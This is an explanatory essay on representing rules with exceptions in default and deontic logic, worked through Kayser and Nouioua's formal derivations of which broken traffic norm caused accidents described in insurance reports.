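# Defeasible norms: how rules with exceptions are represented, how they conflict, and how a breach is traced to a norm

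## Rules with exceptions and the logic of defaults

A defeasible norm is a rule about what people should do or what should happen that holds in normal cases but not in exceptional ones. "Stay in your lane", "keep your promises" and "wait your turn" are examples. A driver may leave the lane to pass a parked van, and a surgeon may break a lunch date to finish an operation. Adults apply hundreds of such rules every day, and few could list all the exceptions to any one of them.

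Representing a rule like "stay in your lane" takes two kinds of logic, because the rule states a duty and the duty has exceptions. Deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission, grew out of a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Non-monotonic logic, which deals with conclusions that a reasoner may later have to withdraw, came out of artificial intelligence research in the late 1970s, when programmers wanted machines to draw everyday inferences from incomplete information.

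### Two senses of "norm"

The word "norm" covers both what normally happens and what ought to be done. It is a regularity that birds fly and that a parked car stays where its owner left it, and an exception, such as a penguin, is not a breach. Drivers have a duty to stop at a red light, even in a town where most drivers ignore it.

People constantly combine regularities and duties when they read. In *Representing Knowledge about Norms*, the computer scientists Daniel Kayser and Farid Nouioua discuss a sentence typical of drivers' reports to their insurers: "The car before me braked suddenly." In strict logic, this implies only that at some time some car was in front of the writer and braked. A human reader also infers that both cars were heading the same way with nothing between them, which is a regularity, and that the writer had to brake to avoid an accident, which is a duty. Kayser and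 Nouioua count both as norms. They study the norms of common sense rather than legal reasoning, and they point out that the norms of driving go well beyond the highway code.

They also connect the two senses with the rule that people normally do what they must. In their notation, Must(F, X, t) means that at moment t agent X has to bring about the effect F, and Holds(F, X, t+1) means that F is true of X at the next moment. The rule lets a reasoner infer that a duty is fulfilled unless something contradicts that conclusion. If a witness saw the driver outside the lane, the reasoner drops the prediction but keeps the duty, so the driver has committed a violation. An exception, by contrast, removes the duty itself.

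Some default assumptions are about which duty is in force. In *KR & R*, their lecture slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) include a city's speed limit among conventional defaults, meaning that the usual limit applies unless something indicates otherwise. A driver who sees no sign uses this convention to work out the limit, and other drivers rely on people mostly complying with it.

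### Why the exceptions do not fit inside the rule

A strict rule has no exceptions, and logicians write it as an ordinary implication, such as "if a vehicle is moving, it must be in its normal lane." This rule is false, because a vehicle may leave its lane to overtake. Restricting the rule to vehicles that are not overtaking handles that case, but the rule still needs exceptions for roadworks, a fallen tree, a police officer waving traffic across, and an ambulance coming up behind. Each exception is easy to add, but there is no natural end to the list.

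Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the qualification problem, and they first encountered it when reasoning about actions. Braking stops a car if the brakes work, the road is not a sheet of ice, the car is not going too fast, and so on. Kayser and Nouioua write that they cannot list all such circumstances and do not want to. They assume instead that an action is available to the driver and write separate rules for the few situations in which it is not, such as a mechanical fault or a loss of control.

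Even with a complete list of exceptions, a reasoner using an implication whose premise includes "no roadworks, no fallen tree, no police officer" could draw the conclusion only after establishing every one of those negatives. A five-line accident report does not state that no tree had fallen. Readers assume it because the report mentions no fallen tree, much as a travel agent who finds no direct flight in the database tells the client that there is none. A usable representation of a defeasible norm has to permit this kind of inference and allow it to be withdrawn if an exception comes to light.

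### Inference that new facts can undo

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when someone adds more. In symbols, if Σ entails φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ also entails φ for any set of premises Σ′. Mathematicians depend on this property, since a proved theorem should still hold after someone proves another one.

Everyday reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can lead a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion even if none of the earlier information was false. In the stock example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), a reasoner hears that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies, then hears that Tweety is a penguin and withdraws the conclusion. Any logic that reproduces this behaviour is also non-monotonic. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) described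 the conclusions of such reasoning as beliefs that the reasoner may well modify or reject after later observations, and proposed the formalism on which Kayser and Nouioua build.

### Reiter's default rules

A default rule licenses a conclusion from its premise as long as nothing known contradicts it. In Reiter's logic it has three parts:

A : B / C

A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the conclusion. If the reasoner has established A, and B is consistent with everything the reasoner accepts, the reasoner may conclude C. The reasoner needs grounds for A, but for B it is enough that there are no grounds against it.

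In a normal default the justification and the conclusion are the same:

A : B / B

In default logic, "birds fly" means that if x is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that x flies, we conclude that x flies. Antoniou writes the presumption of innocence the same way in a survey of default logic, with "accused" as the prerequisite and "innocent" as both the justification and the conclusion.

A semi-normal default has an extra condition in the justification that does not reappear in the conclusion:

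A : B ∧ C / B

Kayser and Nouioua abbreviate this to A : B [C]. The bracket is the place for a known exception, written as the assumption that the exception is absent. Their rule for lanes is of this kind. With their predicates turned into plain words, it reads:

moving : must-keep-lane ∧ ¬overtaking / must-keep-lane

Suppose the only known fact is that a certain vehicle is moving, which satisfies the default's prerequisite. The justification is that the vehicle has a duty to keep its lane and is not overtaking. This is consistent with what is known, so the default applies, and the reasoner concludes that the vehicle must keep its lane. The reasoner then applies the rule that people do what they are obliged to do, and expects the vehicle to be in its lane a moment later. The first inference depends on the assumption that the vehicle is not overtaking, but the reasoner never concludes that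 this is so.

If the reasoner then learns that the vehicle is overtaking, the prerequisite still holds, but the justification contradicts what the reasoner knows. The default no longer applies, so the reasoner can no longer conclude that the duty holds. The expectation about the vehicle's position depended on the duty, so adding one premise removes both conclusions.

Blocking the default leaves open whether the driver must keep the lane, and another rule may settle the question. A rule about solid centre lines could still impose the duty on an overtaking driver. If the exception were a strict rule, "whoever overtakes has no duty to keep the lane", the rule about solid lines would produce a contradiction or have no effect.

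Sometimes a drafter wants a strict exception. Antoniou's example from German law has a normal default that a foreigner who has committed a crime is expelled, and a separate rule that a political refugee is not. Once the refugee's status is known, the separate rule yields "not expelled", which contradicts the default's justification. The default doesn't mention refugees, so a drafter can add such exceptions later without changing it.

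### Extensions, and how two of them arise

When a theory contains many defaults, applying one may block another. Reiter therefore defined the result of default reasoning as an extension, which is roughly a set of conclusions reached by applying as many defaults as consistency allows. An extension consists only of the known facts, the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in the set and whose justification is consistent with the set, and everything that follows from these by ordinary logic.

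The definition is circular because the consistency test applies to the finished set, including conclusions that the reasoner has not yet drawn. In practice, one guesses a set and checks it. For the overtaking vehicle, the set "moving, overtaking, must keep lane" fails the check because no applicable default produces the duty to keep lane. The set "moving, overtaking", with its logical consequences, passes and is the only extension.

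Two opposed defaults can produce two extensions. Suppose that someone had written the lane rule and its exception as a pair of normal defaults:

moving : must-keep-lane / must-keep-lane

overtaking : ¬must-keep-lane / ¬must-keep-lane

The vehicle is moving and overtaking, so both prerequisites hold. Whichever rule a reasoner applies first blocks the other. Starting with the rule for moving vehicles leads to the conclusion that the duty exists, while starting with the rule for overtaking leads to the conclusion that it does not. Both resulting sets pass the check, but they cannot be merged because they contradict each other.

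The textbook case is the "Nixon diamond". Quakers are generally pacifists, Republicans generally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what every extension contains, and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner treats the contents of any extension as acceptable, which identifies the possible positions but leaves the choice among them to other considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the credulous approach to practical reasoning, where someone must eventually act, and the sceptical approach to deciding what to believe.

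Unlike the Nixon diamond, the lane example has an answer that every driver knows. Overtaking vehicles are a subclass of moving vehicles, and by the principle of specificity, a rule for a narrower class of cases prevails over a more general one. Reiter's logic does not include this principle, so whoever writes the rules must encode the preference explicitly.

Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found this to be a general problem. Most common defaults look normal individually, but in combination they can lead to unintended conclusions, and the solution is sometimes to rewrite them in a non-normal form. Adding more normal defaults does not help, because theories made up only of normal defaults are semi-monotonic, a property that Kayser and Nouioua cite in explaining their own choice of notation. Semi-monotonicity means that after another normal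 default is added, every old extension is contained in some new one. If the rule for moving vehicles already yields an extension in which the overtaking driver must keep the lane, no further normal default can remove that conclusion, but moving "not overtaking" into the rule's justification does.

A theory of normal defaults always has at least one extension, but a theory with the semi-normal defaults needed to control interactions may have none, as Reiter and Criscuolo (1981) warned in *On Interacting Defaults*. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem arrive at the same moment at a junction of three roads. Ben is on Ann's right, Cem on Ben's, and Ann on Cem's. Three semi-normal defaults let each driver go unless the driver on the right goes. If Ann goes, Cem does not, so nothing stops Ben, and once Ben goes, Ann's default loses its justification. The same happens whichever driver one starts with. If nobody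 goes, all three defaults apply, so everybody should go. The theory therefore has no extension, although each rule is sensible on its own.

### Obligation and permission

In the lane rule "must" was just part of a label. Deontic logic gives it a logic of its own. Von Wright's 1951 paper, which in the account of McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, essentially founded the academic discipline, treated obligation as a relative of necessity. The usual operators are O and P. O p means "it is obligatory that p" and P p means "it is permissible that p", and one of them defines the other:

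P p = ¬O ¬p

Something is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory, and forbidden when its opposite is obligatory. Obligation parallels necessity, except that it does not imply truth. People often fail to do what is obligatory, so p does not follow from O p ("p is obligatory").

The best-known system, standard deontic logic (SDL), adds one rule and two axioms to propositional logic. The rule makes every logical truth obligatory. The distribution axiom, O(p → q) → (O p → O q), makes q obligatory whenever p and p → q are both obligatory. The consistency axiom, O p → ¬O ¬p, prevents p and ¬p from both being obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains both axioms through possible worlds. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory holds in it, and O p is true when p holds in every acceptable world. The consistency axiom then amounts to the assumption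 that at least one world is acceptable.

Suppose that someone has promised Jones to be at a meeting and promised Smith to stay away from it. Let p be attendance. Three lines are enough for a contradiction:

1. O p (the promise to Jones)
2. O ¬p (the promise to Smith)
3. ¬O ¬p (from line 1 by the consistency axiom, contradicting line 2)

An acceptable world would have to include both attendance and absence, which is impossible. But people do make incompatible promises, and they seem to owe something to both parties.

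The clash can also arise from a single promise. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, you ought to keep a promise to help a friend. If you keep it, you ought not to apologise, and if you break it, you ought to apologise. You do break it. On a natural translation into SDL, the four statements are inconsistent, because the duty to keep the promise yields a duty not to apologise, while the breach yields a duty to apologise.

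Deleting the consistency axiom does not fix SDL, because the remaining rules still let us derive an obligation to bring about p ∧ ¬p from O p and O ¬p. A contradiction implies every statement, and in SDL anything that follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. Two conflicting promises would therefore make everything obligatory.

One defence of SDL is that it describes all-things-considered obligations, those that remain after the reasoner has decided which promise takes priority. O p and O ¬p then never occur together, because the reasoner has already rejected one of them. This defence is coherent, but it leaves the weighing of one norm against another outside the logic, when that weighing is what needs explaining.

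SDL handles exceptions as badly as conflicts, because it is monotonic. Without qualification, the lane rule is moving → O lane, where "lane" means that the vehicle is in its normal lane. If the vehicle is moving, O lane follows. It still follows if we add that the vehicle is overtaking or that a tree has fallen across the road, because both premises remain. Putting the whole conditional under the operator, as O(moving → lane), changes little, since this entails O(moving ∧ overtaking → lane), and the same holds for any other added fact. Adding a rule that overtaking vehicles have no such duty, overtaking → ¬O lane, produces a contradiction for an overtaking vehicle instead of an exception. The remaining option is to write "not overtaking" into the premise, which leads back to the endless list of exceptions.

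Kayser and Nouioua avoid these results by keeping duties inside default logic. Their Must is an ordinary predicate, not a modal operator, and defaults such as the lane rule determine when it applies. They give it no counterpart of the consistency axiom, so if two rules impose opposite duties on the same driver at the same moment, both duties can stand in the theory together. The conflict arises when the rule that people do what they must is applied to both duties. The resulting outcomes are incompatible, so the theory has two extensions, one for each duty the driver might fulfil. Determining which duty the driver should fulfil requires a priority between the norms, which neither SDL nor Reiter's original logic provides.

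## A child runs into the road: choosing among three norms

A driver writes to an insurance company that a child suddenly rushed into the street, and that the driver swerved to avoid the child and hit a parked vehicle. Kayser and Nouioua, in *About Norms and Causes*, a 2004 companion to their paper on representing norms, use this sentence to ask which broken norm caused the accident. They consider three norms:

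- N1: "under all circumstances, one must have control over one's vehicle"
- N2: "harming a person must be avoided"
- N3: "persons must not rush on causeways"

They use "causeways" to mean roadways. In their view, the driver broke N1 and obeyed N2, while the child broke N3. They think a reader will pick the child's breach as the cause.

### Finding norms by asking why

Kayser and Nouioua care about the cause because they want to collect norms. A programmer who needs a catalogue of concepts can start from dictionaries and thesauri, which list kinds and parts of things, but no reference work lists what drivers normally do or should do. Writers seldom mention these norms, because readers already know them, but they do mention departures from them. Kayser and Nouioua therefore propose to take an abnormal event, ask why it happened, and infer the norm from the answer.

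They borrow an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which someone lights a cigarette and an explosion follows. In a home, a sensible explanation is that gas was leaking, while in an oil refinery it is that someone was smoking. Both cases involve a flame and something explosive, but gas should not leak in a home and people should not smoke in a refinery, and each explanation names what should not have been there. Experiments support this. Henne, Bello and colleagues report in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* that people more often select norm-violating factors than norm-conforming ones as the cause of an outcome.

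Accident reports suit the method because they are short and plentiful, and because driving has few enough norms that someone might list them all. Kayser and Nouioua analysed 73 reports by hand. Drivers tend to play down their own responsibility in these reports, sometimes with an excuse so transparent that a reader takes it as an admission. This matters less than one might expect, because the aim is to find the norms that drivers have in mind. In *Une expérience de sémantique inférentielle*, Nouioua and Kayser later kept only those reports from which an ordinary reader could tell, without the sketch that sometimes comes with the form, what the writer took the cause to be.

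### From the swerve back to the child

Suppose an insurance clerk asks the driver why the car hit the parked vehicle. The answer "I lost control" would cite a breach of N1, but Kayser and Nouioua call this answer misleading. A loss of control can explain almost every accident, from a skid on ice to a missed bend, so the clerk would learn very little about this one.

The clerk then asks why the driver lost control, and the driver mentions the child, which is a better explanation. When the child appeared, N1 and N2 conflicted. Driving straight on would have satisfied N1 and broken N2, while swerving satisfied N2 and broke N1. Kayser and Nouioua call N2 "more imperative" and treat the breach of N1 as a consequence of obeying it. But obeying N2 is normal behaviour, and they want to trace an abnormal event back to something abnormal. Nouioua's *Raisonnement stratifié à base de normes pour inférer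 les causes* states the general hypothesis that the cause of a normal event is the norm, and the cause of an abnormal event is the violation of a norm.

So the clerk also asks why the child was in the road, and arrives at N3. The child rushed out, which people must not do, and nothing in the driver's statement excuses it.

Two steps in this argument are open to challenge. First, a driver who turns the wheel on purpose and misses the child has arguably kept control. If so, the driver never broke N1, and the clerk reaches N3 without having to excuse anything. Second, the clerk could go further and ask why the child ran, and might learn that a parent looked away, which is a breach of another norm. The driver does not mention a parent, so a reader of the report stops at the child. Kayser and Nouioua are looking for the cause that a reader would infer from the text, and a fuller text might have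 led to a different one.

The example also shows a gap in the method. Nobody broke N2, so an analyst who collected only violated norms would miss it, even though N2 is the reason for the swerve.

### A language for duties and abilities

To let a computer repeat this kind of reasoning, Kayser and Nouioua use the Holds and Must of their other paper, written here as HOLDS(p, X, t) and MUST-DO(p, X, t), where p is a property, X an agent and t a state. Two more predicates join them:

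- ABLE-TO-DO(p, X, t) means that in state t the agent is in a position to bring about p.
- NORMALLY(p, X, t) means that in the normal course of events p will be true of the agent in the next state.

Because p can be the name of any property, a single rule can cover stopping, slowing down and keeping control. Logicians call this reification. If a property involves a second party, Kayser and Nouioua include that party in the property, so "follows A" becomes a single property of B.

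States are numbered from 0, and each lasts as long as the relevant facts stay the same. An agent's decision belongs to the state before the one in which the action happens. An anomaly therefore spans two states, with a duty in the first and a failure to meet it in the second. Only events that happened get a state. Hitting the child, the event that mattered most to the driver, never happened, so it can affect the reasoning only through what the driver must and can do.

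MUST-DO and ABLE-TO-DO resemble the obligation and permission operators of deontic logic, but neither can be defined in terms of the other. If they were related as obligation and permission are, a driver who could not stop because the brakes had failed would have a duty not to stop.

Two rules derive a primary anomaly, which the 2004 papers call a "basic anomaly":

(F) MUST-DO(p, X, t) ∧ ABLE-TO-DO(p, X, t) ∧ ¬HOLDS(p, X, t+1) → primary anomaly

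(F′) ABNORMAL-PERTURBATION(p, X, t) → primary anomaly

Rule F covers an agent who had a duty, could have fulfilled it and did not. Rule F′ covers an outside factor that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If an earlier event made a duty impossible to fulfil, the failure is only a derived anomaly.

### The fire engine, line by line

Kayser and Nouioua demonstrate the rules on a simpler report, B21 in their collection, in which the writer stopped to let a fire engine through and the car behind hit the writer's car. They assume that earlier software has already turned the French sentence into logical facts. They worked backwards from the logic to avoid getting stuck on linguistic problems that might not matter. Language models now often do this conversion. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) describes a shift away from rule-based systems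 and cites work in which language models extract the manoeuvre and the critical pre-crash event from American crash narratives.

Call the writer's car A and the car behind it B. With some predicates renamed for readability, the derivation runs as follows:

1. HOLDS(stops, A, 1). From the report.
2. HOLDS(bumps-into-A, B, 2). From the report.
3. HOLDS(follows-A, B, 2). From the report.
4. HOLDS(follows-A, B, 1). From line 3, by a default: a car that follows another in one state was already following it in the state before.
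5. ¬HOLDS(stops, B, 2). From line 2, by a strict rule: a car that bumps into another has not stopped.
6. MUST-DO(control, B, 0). This is N1, written as a strict rule for every agent and every state.
7. NORMALLY(control, B, 0). From line 6, by a strict rule: what agents must do is what normally happens.
8. HOLDS(control, B, 1). From line 7, by a default: what normally happens does happen.
9. MUST-DO(stops, B, 1). From lines 1 and 4, by a default: if the car in front stops, its follower must stop too, unless the follower is out of control.
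10. ABLE-TO-DO(stops, B, 1). From line 8, by a strict rule: a driver in control is able to stop.
11. Primary anomaly. From lines 5, 9 and 10, by rule F.

The reasoning ends there, with the answer "because vehicle B did not stop at state 2". Although a breach of N1 would make a poor explanation, N1 supports the assumption on line 6 that B was under control, and B's ability to stop depends on that assumption. If the writer had added that B was already sliding on ice in state 1, line 8 would fail, and so would lines 9 and 10, which depend on it. The reasoner would then have to look for another anomaly, perhaps in how B came to be sliding.

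Kayser and Nouioua treat the fire engine only as context, so it does not appear in the derivation. The result would be the same if A had stopped to look at the view. Many readers would then put some of the blame on A, but the rules used here do not allow for that.

Line 10 is also too strong for real traffic, since a car two metres behind another at motorway speed may be under control and still unable to stop in time. Kayser and Nouioua knowingly accept rules like this one. They use a default only where they have strong reasons to think that a report could contain an exception. Everywhere else they use an ordinary implication, even if exceptions are conceivable, because too many defaults would multiply the extensions. Whether they make a rule strict therefore depends on what they think drivers are likely to write to their insurers.

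### The child as a disruptive factor

Neither 2004 paper contains a derivation for the child, so the one below is an illustration that combines rules from both. It relies on a default from *Representing Knowledge about Norms*, in which Kayser and Nouioua classify an unpredictable obstacle as a "disruptive factor" unless the obstacle is a vehicle. Disruptive factors serve as the abnormal perturbations in rule F′. Let D be the driver, state 1 the moment when the child is in the way, and state 2 the collision with the parked car.

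1. HOLDS(has-child-as-obstacle, D, 1). From the report.
2. The obstacle is not predictable for D in state 1. From the word "suddenly".
3. HOLDS(has-child-as-disruptive-factor, D, 1). From lines 1 and 2, by the default about unpredictable obstacles, since a child is not a vehicle.
4. Primary anomaly. From line 3, by the counterpart of rule F′.

Three more premises are enough to deal with the loss of control:

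5. MUST-DO(control, D, 1). This is N1.
6. ¬ABLE-TO-DO(control, D, 1). From lines 1 and 2, on the added assumption that a child in the way can cause a loss of control. By a rule in the same paper, agents cannot preserve a state that an uncontrollable event brings to an end.
7. ¬HOLDS(control, D, 2). This is Kayser and Nouioua's reading of the swerve.
8. Derived anomaly. From lines 5, 6 and 7.

The ranking is the same as in the informal argument, with the child's appearance primary and the loss of control derived from it, but the reasons differ. In the informal argument, the driver faced two duties and gave up the less important one. N2 appears on none of the derivation's eight lines, and the driver there was unable to keep control. The derivation does not allow for a driver who could have gone straight on and chose not to, although saying that someone swerved "in order to avoid" a child implies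 much the same thing.

The parked car is missing from the first four lines as well. Once the child counts as an unpredictable obstacle, the anomaly follows, whether or not the child had anything to do with the collision. If the driver had missed the child comfortably and then hit the parked car while looking at a phone, these rules would still identify the child. The shortcut is tolerable because people writing a short report to an insurer rarely mention a child who played no part in the accident. Line 2 is more suspect because it depends entirely on the word "suddenly", which the driver chose and had a strong motive to use. If the child had been chasing a ball along the kerb for some time, the obstacle would have been predictable, and the reasoner would have to consider the driver's own duties.

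N1 changed from a strict rule in 2004 to a default in 2006. The strict rule binds the swerving driver like everyone else, so the driver violates it and has an excuse. *Using Answer Set Programming in an Inference-Based approach to Natural Language Semantics*, by Nouioua and Nicolas, describes the 2006 program, which computes the consistent sets of conclusions that default rules allow. Under its version of N1, a driver must keep control of the vehicle at a given time unless the program can derive that there is no such duty or that the vehicle is already out of control. The driver of a spinning car therefore does not commit a new breach at every moment of the spin. A programmer could also use the no-duty condition to exempt drivers who swerve to save someone, and those drivers would then violate nothing. The rules printed in the paper do not include this exemption.

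The closest they come to N2 is a rule that a driver must avoid any obstacle. It applies equally to a child, a guardrail and a parked car, so the swerving driver would have one duty to avoid the child and another to avoid the parked car. The rule does not give the child's life priority over damage to the car.

### What a disturbance leaves out

N3, the norm that Kayser and Nouioua say was broken, is also missing from the derivation. The derivation records that something disturbed the driver, but not that the child had a duty and failed to fulfil it. Nouioua's *Why did the accident happen?* gives unforeseeable gravel or oil on the road as examples of disruptive factors, and the formalism treats the child the same way.

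The whole system treats pedestrians this way. Kayser and Nouioua assume that every primary anomaly can be expressed with a "kernel" of seven predicates, all of which describe vehicles: whether a vehicle stops, starts, runs slowly, goes backwards, changes speed, is under control or meets a disruptive factor. In the 2006 program, the counterpart of rule F requires the agent to be a vehicle, while a disruptive factor can be any object, so a child can be a disruptive factor but not an agent. Nouioua's French paper lists the duties that its rules can derive, such as keeping control, avoiding an obstacle, driving slowly and stopping. None of these duties applies to pedestrians, although the system has a predicate for pedestrians.

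The omission matters most for the project's original purpose, which Nouioua's *Norm Based Causal Reasoning in Textual Corpus* describes as extracting norms by detecting their violations. An analyst who reads "disruptive factor: child" in the output learns no norm about pedestrians. A deer, which has no duties, would produce the same kind of output. The analyst has to supply N3 from common knowledge, the source from which the method was supposed to extract it.

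Treating the runner as a disturbance also removes the exceptions to N3. Someone may run into the road to pull a toddler away from a bus, or to escape from a burning shop. If N3 were written as a defeasible norm, a reasoner could conclude that this person broke no norm. The runner's reasons make no difference to whether the event counts as a disturbance. This treatment also fits poorly with Nouioua's own account of causation, which prefers as a cause a voluntary action that changes what would otherwise have happened. Running into the road is such an action, unlike a patch of oil.

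The loss is smaller for an insurer. An ordinary reader would answer "Because a child ran into the road", and the insurer could infer from this that the driver was probably not at fault. There is also a case for not recording a four-year-old as having broken a duty. Kayser and Nouioua count an agent as able to do something even if the attempt would fail, provided the agent could not have known beforehand that it would. Their definition does not take age into account, so rule F would treat a small child as severely as a careless adult.

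The 2004 language could express N3, because rule F there applies to agents in general. In the notation for semi-normal defaults, one version would be:

HOLDS(beside-road, X, t) : MUST-DO(not-rush-out, X, t) [¬HOLDS(in-emergency, X, t)]

If another rule specified when a pedestrian is able to comply, rule F would derive the child's breach as a primary anomaly. The default about unpredictable obstacles would then have to exclude people as well as vehicles. Otherwise, the child's dash into the road would count twice, as a breach by the child and as a disturbance for the driver.

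### The most specific norm or the avoidable breach

Nouioua describes the cause of an accident as the violation of the most specific norm in the text, and Nouioua and Kayser repeat the idea in their French paper. Rule F instead tests whether the agent had a duty and was able to fulfil it.

Specificity works well when one norm covers a narrower class of cases than another. Drivers following another car are a subclass of drivers, so in the fire-engine report the follower's duty to stop is more specific than N1. Kayser and Nouioua have a similar rule for bends: if a driver was in a bend and then lost control, the reasoner assumes by default that the driver should have slowed down and did not. "Failed to slow down for the bend" is more informative than "lost control", and a driver can act on it next time.

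The child's case does not fit this pattern, because N1 applies to drivers and N3 to people on foot, and neither group is part of the other. N3 is more specific only in the looser sense that its breach would explain far fewer accidents. That makes it informative, but rarity is a poor guide to causes. If the parked car had been displaying an expired permit, its owner would have broken a very narrow norm, but hardly anyone would call that the cause of the collision.

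Asking which breach the agent could have avoided only partly rules out the permit as the cause, because the owner could easily have renewed it. The analysis still needs a way to connect that breach to the crash. For the driver, the result depends on what "could" means. The driver was physically able to hold the wheel straight, and if that is enough for ABLE-TO-DO, rule F makes the breach of N1 a primary anomaly and assigns blame to the driver. To get the intended answer, ABLE-TO-DO must exclude actions that would harm a person. This gives N2 priority implicitly, through the definition of ability, whereas ranking the two duties would make that priority explicit.

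Avoidability works better when one failure leads to another. Suppose a driver takes a bend too fast, loses control and slides into a stopped car. The driver has broken the norm about bends and, apparently, the norm about stopping behind other cars. Neither norm is narrower than the other, so specificity gives no way to choose between them. The driver could no longer stop by the time the stopped car was a hazard, but could have slowed down before the bend, and most people would name the failure to slow down.

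The researchers used both criteria, at different stages. Nouioua's question for human readers is which violated norm is the most specific, and the team settled the expected answers by hand. The program checks duty and ability but never compares norms for specificity, so any preference for narrow norms comes from the people who wrote its rules. If no narrower norm fits a report, the program falls back on N1. In an example from Nouioua and Nicolas, an overtaking car, vehicle B, loses control, hits the central guardrail and cuts across the path of the report's writer. The writer gives no reason for the loss of control, and the program's answer is that vehicle B lost control.

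Both criteria identify one main cause. *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead predicts how responsibility for a filmed accident divides among those involved. The difference would matter in the child's case if the driver had also been going slightly too fast past a school. Kayser and Nouioua's procedure stops at the first primary anomaly it derives, so if that anomaly is the child running into the road, the procedure never checks the driver's speed.

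## A collision beside a hedge: tracing a breach back to an earlier duty

In the fire-engine report, every driver in control of a vehicle counted as able to stop. The first report in Kayser and Nouioua's collection needs a more precise test of ability, because its main character is in control of his car but cannot stop in time.

A driver reports beginning to turn right when Mr L's car came the other way, partly in the driver's lane. The driver was going slowly and stopped at once. Mr L was going faster, could not do the same, and scraped his car along the driver's front bumper. The driver adds that Mr L could not be seen earlier because he was on the left of the road, overtaking a parked vehicle, and a hedge hid the street.

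Mr L had a duty to stop but was unable to, so his failure is a derived anomaly. To explain the accident, the reasoner has to go back and find out why he could not stop.

### Three states

Kayser and Nouioua divide the report into three states. Call the writer's car A and Mr L's car L.

- **State 0** is the same in every report. Each vehicle is under control and none has stopped. Both properties persist into later states unless something contradicts them.
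- **State 1** has A turning right, fairly slowly. L approaches from the opposite direction, overtaking, partly in A's lane and not fairly slowly.
- **State 2** has A stopped, L still moving, and the two cars in contact.

Kayser and Nouioua find no anomaly in state 1, although Mr L's position on the road looks like an obvious breach. They apply the lane rule's exemption for overtaking vehicles, because the writer mentions that Mr L was overtaking.

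However, the exemption has a gap. A duty about where a car should be in state 1 holds in state 0, and the listed facts don't include Mr L overtaking in state 0. The lane rule therefore gives him a duty in state 0 to keep to his lane, and in state 1 he is out of it. If the program also included an action for keeping to a lane, it could derive a primary anomaly from this and stop before checking his speed. A rule that a car overtaking in one state was also overtaking in the previous state would close the gap.

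### When a driver is able to stop

Kayser and Nouioua compute ability from actions. A table pairs each effect with the action that people would normally think of as producing it, such as stopping with braking. The agent is able to bring about the effect if that action is available:

ABLE-TO-DO(p, X, t) ↔ some action a is a potential cause of p, and AVAILABLE(a, p, X, t)

By default, every action is available. Strict rules provide four exceptions:

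- The driver performs the action, but a technical problem such as a brake failure defeats it.
- A precondition of the action does not hold.
- The action consists of keeping things as they are, and an event outside the driver's control brings that state to an end.
- The vehicle is out of control, which makes all of its driver's actions unavailable.

Mr L falls under the second exception. In this system, braking stops a car by the next state only if the car is already going fairly slowly. This rule is a crude substitute for calculating a stopping distance, which would require speeds and distances that drivers do not put in their reports. Mr L could press the brake pedal in state 1, but "unavailable" here means only that pressing it would not stop the car in time.

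The table lists at most one voluntary action for each effect, apart from the action of keeping a state as it is. With this restriction, once the program has ruled out braking, it can conclude that Mr L could not stop. Otherwise, it would also have to rule out the handbrake and everything else a driver might try.

Kayser and Nouioua define an available action as one whose preconditions are met as far as the agent knows, but their rule for preconditions depends on the facts. The difference does not matter for Mr L, who could see his speedometer. It would matter for a driver who brakes on invisible ice, and there the rule based on facts gives the fairer result. If ability depended on the driver's beliefs, this driver would count as able to stop, and would be treated as the source of a primary anomaly for failing to do so.

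### The duty one state earlier

The step back in time uses a rule that turns a precondition into a duty:

MUST-DO(p, X, t) ∧ ¬HOLDS(p, X, t) ∧ PRECONDITION(p, q) → MUST-DO(q, X, t−1)

In words, if an agent has to bring about p, p is not yet true, and the action for p works only when q is true, then the agent had a duty one state earlier to bring about q. Kayser and Nouioua call this the backpropagation of duties. The full derivation for Mr L, with some predicates renamed, is:

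1. HOLDS(collides-with-A, L, 2). From the report.
2. HOLDS(has-A-as-obstacle, L, 1). From line 1, by a default: vehicles that collide were obstacles to each other one state earlier.
3. MUST-DO(stops, L, 1). From line 2, by a strict rule: if two vehicles are obstacles to each other in the same lane and face opposite ways, both must stop.
4. ¬AVAILABLE(brake, stops, L, 1). L was not going fairly slowly, so the precondition fails.
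5. ¬ABLE-TO-DO(stops, L, 1). From line 4, since braking is the only action listed for stopping.
6. ¬HOLDS(stops, L, 2). From the report.
7. Derived anomaly. From lines 3, 5 and 6.
8. ¬HOLDS(stops, L, 1). Carried forward from state 0 by persistence.
9. MUST-DO(drives-slowly, L, 0). From lines 3 and 8, by backpropagation.
10. AVAILABLE(brake, drives-slowly, L, 0). By default. Slowing down has no precondition here.
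11. ABLE-TO-DO(drives-slowly, L, 0). From line 10.
12. ¬HOLDS(drives-slowly, L, 1). From the report.
13. Primary anomaly. From lines 9, 11 and 12.

Braking would have slowed Mr L's car in state 0, but could no longer stop it in state 1. The writer had the same two duties as Mr L and fulfilled both by driving slowly and then stopping. Kayser and Nouioua sum up the cause as Mr L's failure to brake at the beginning, when he could have.

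Line 9 depends on hindsight. The program starts from a collision in state 2, infers an obstacle in state 1, and from that infers what Mr L should have done in state 0, before he had met the obstacle. Most readers would agree that he should have slowed down, but their reason would be that someone who overtakes beside a hedge cannot see who is coming and ought to be able to stop. The hedge appears nowhere in the derivation, and all thirteen lines could still be derived if the road were open and the view clear.

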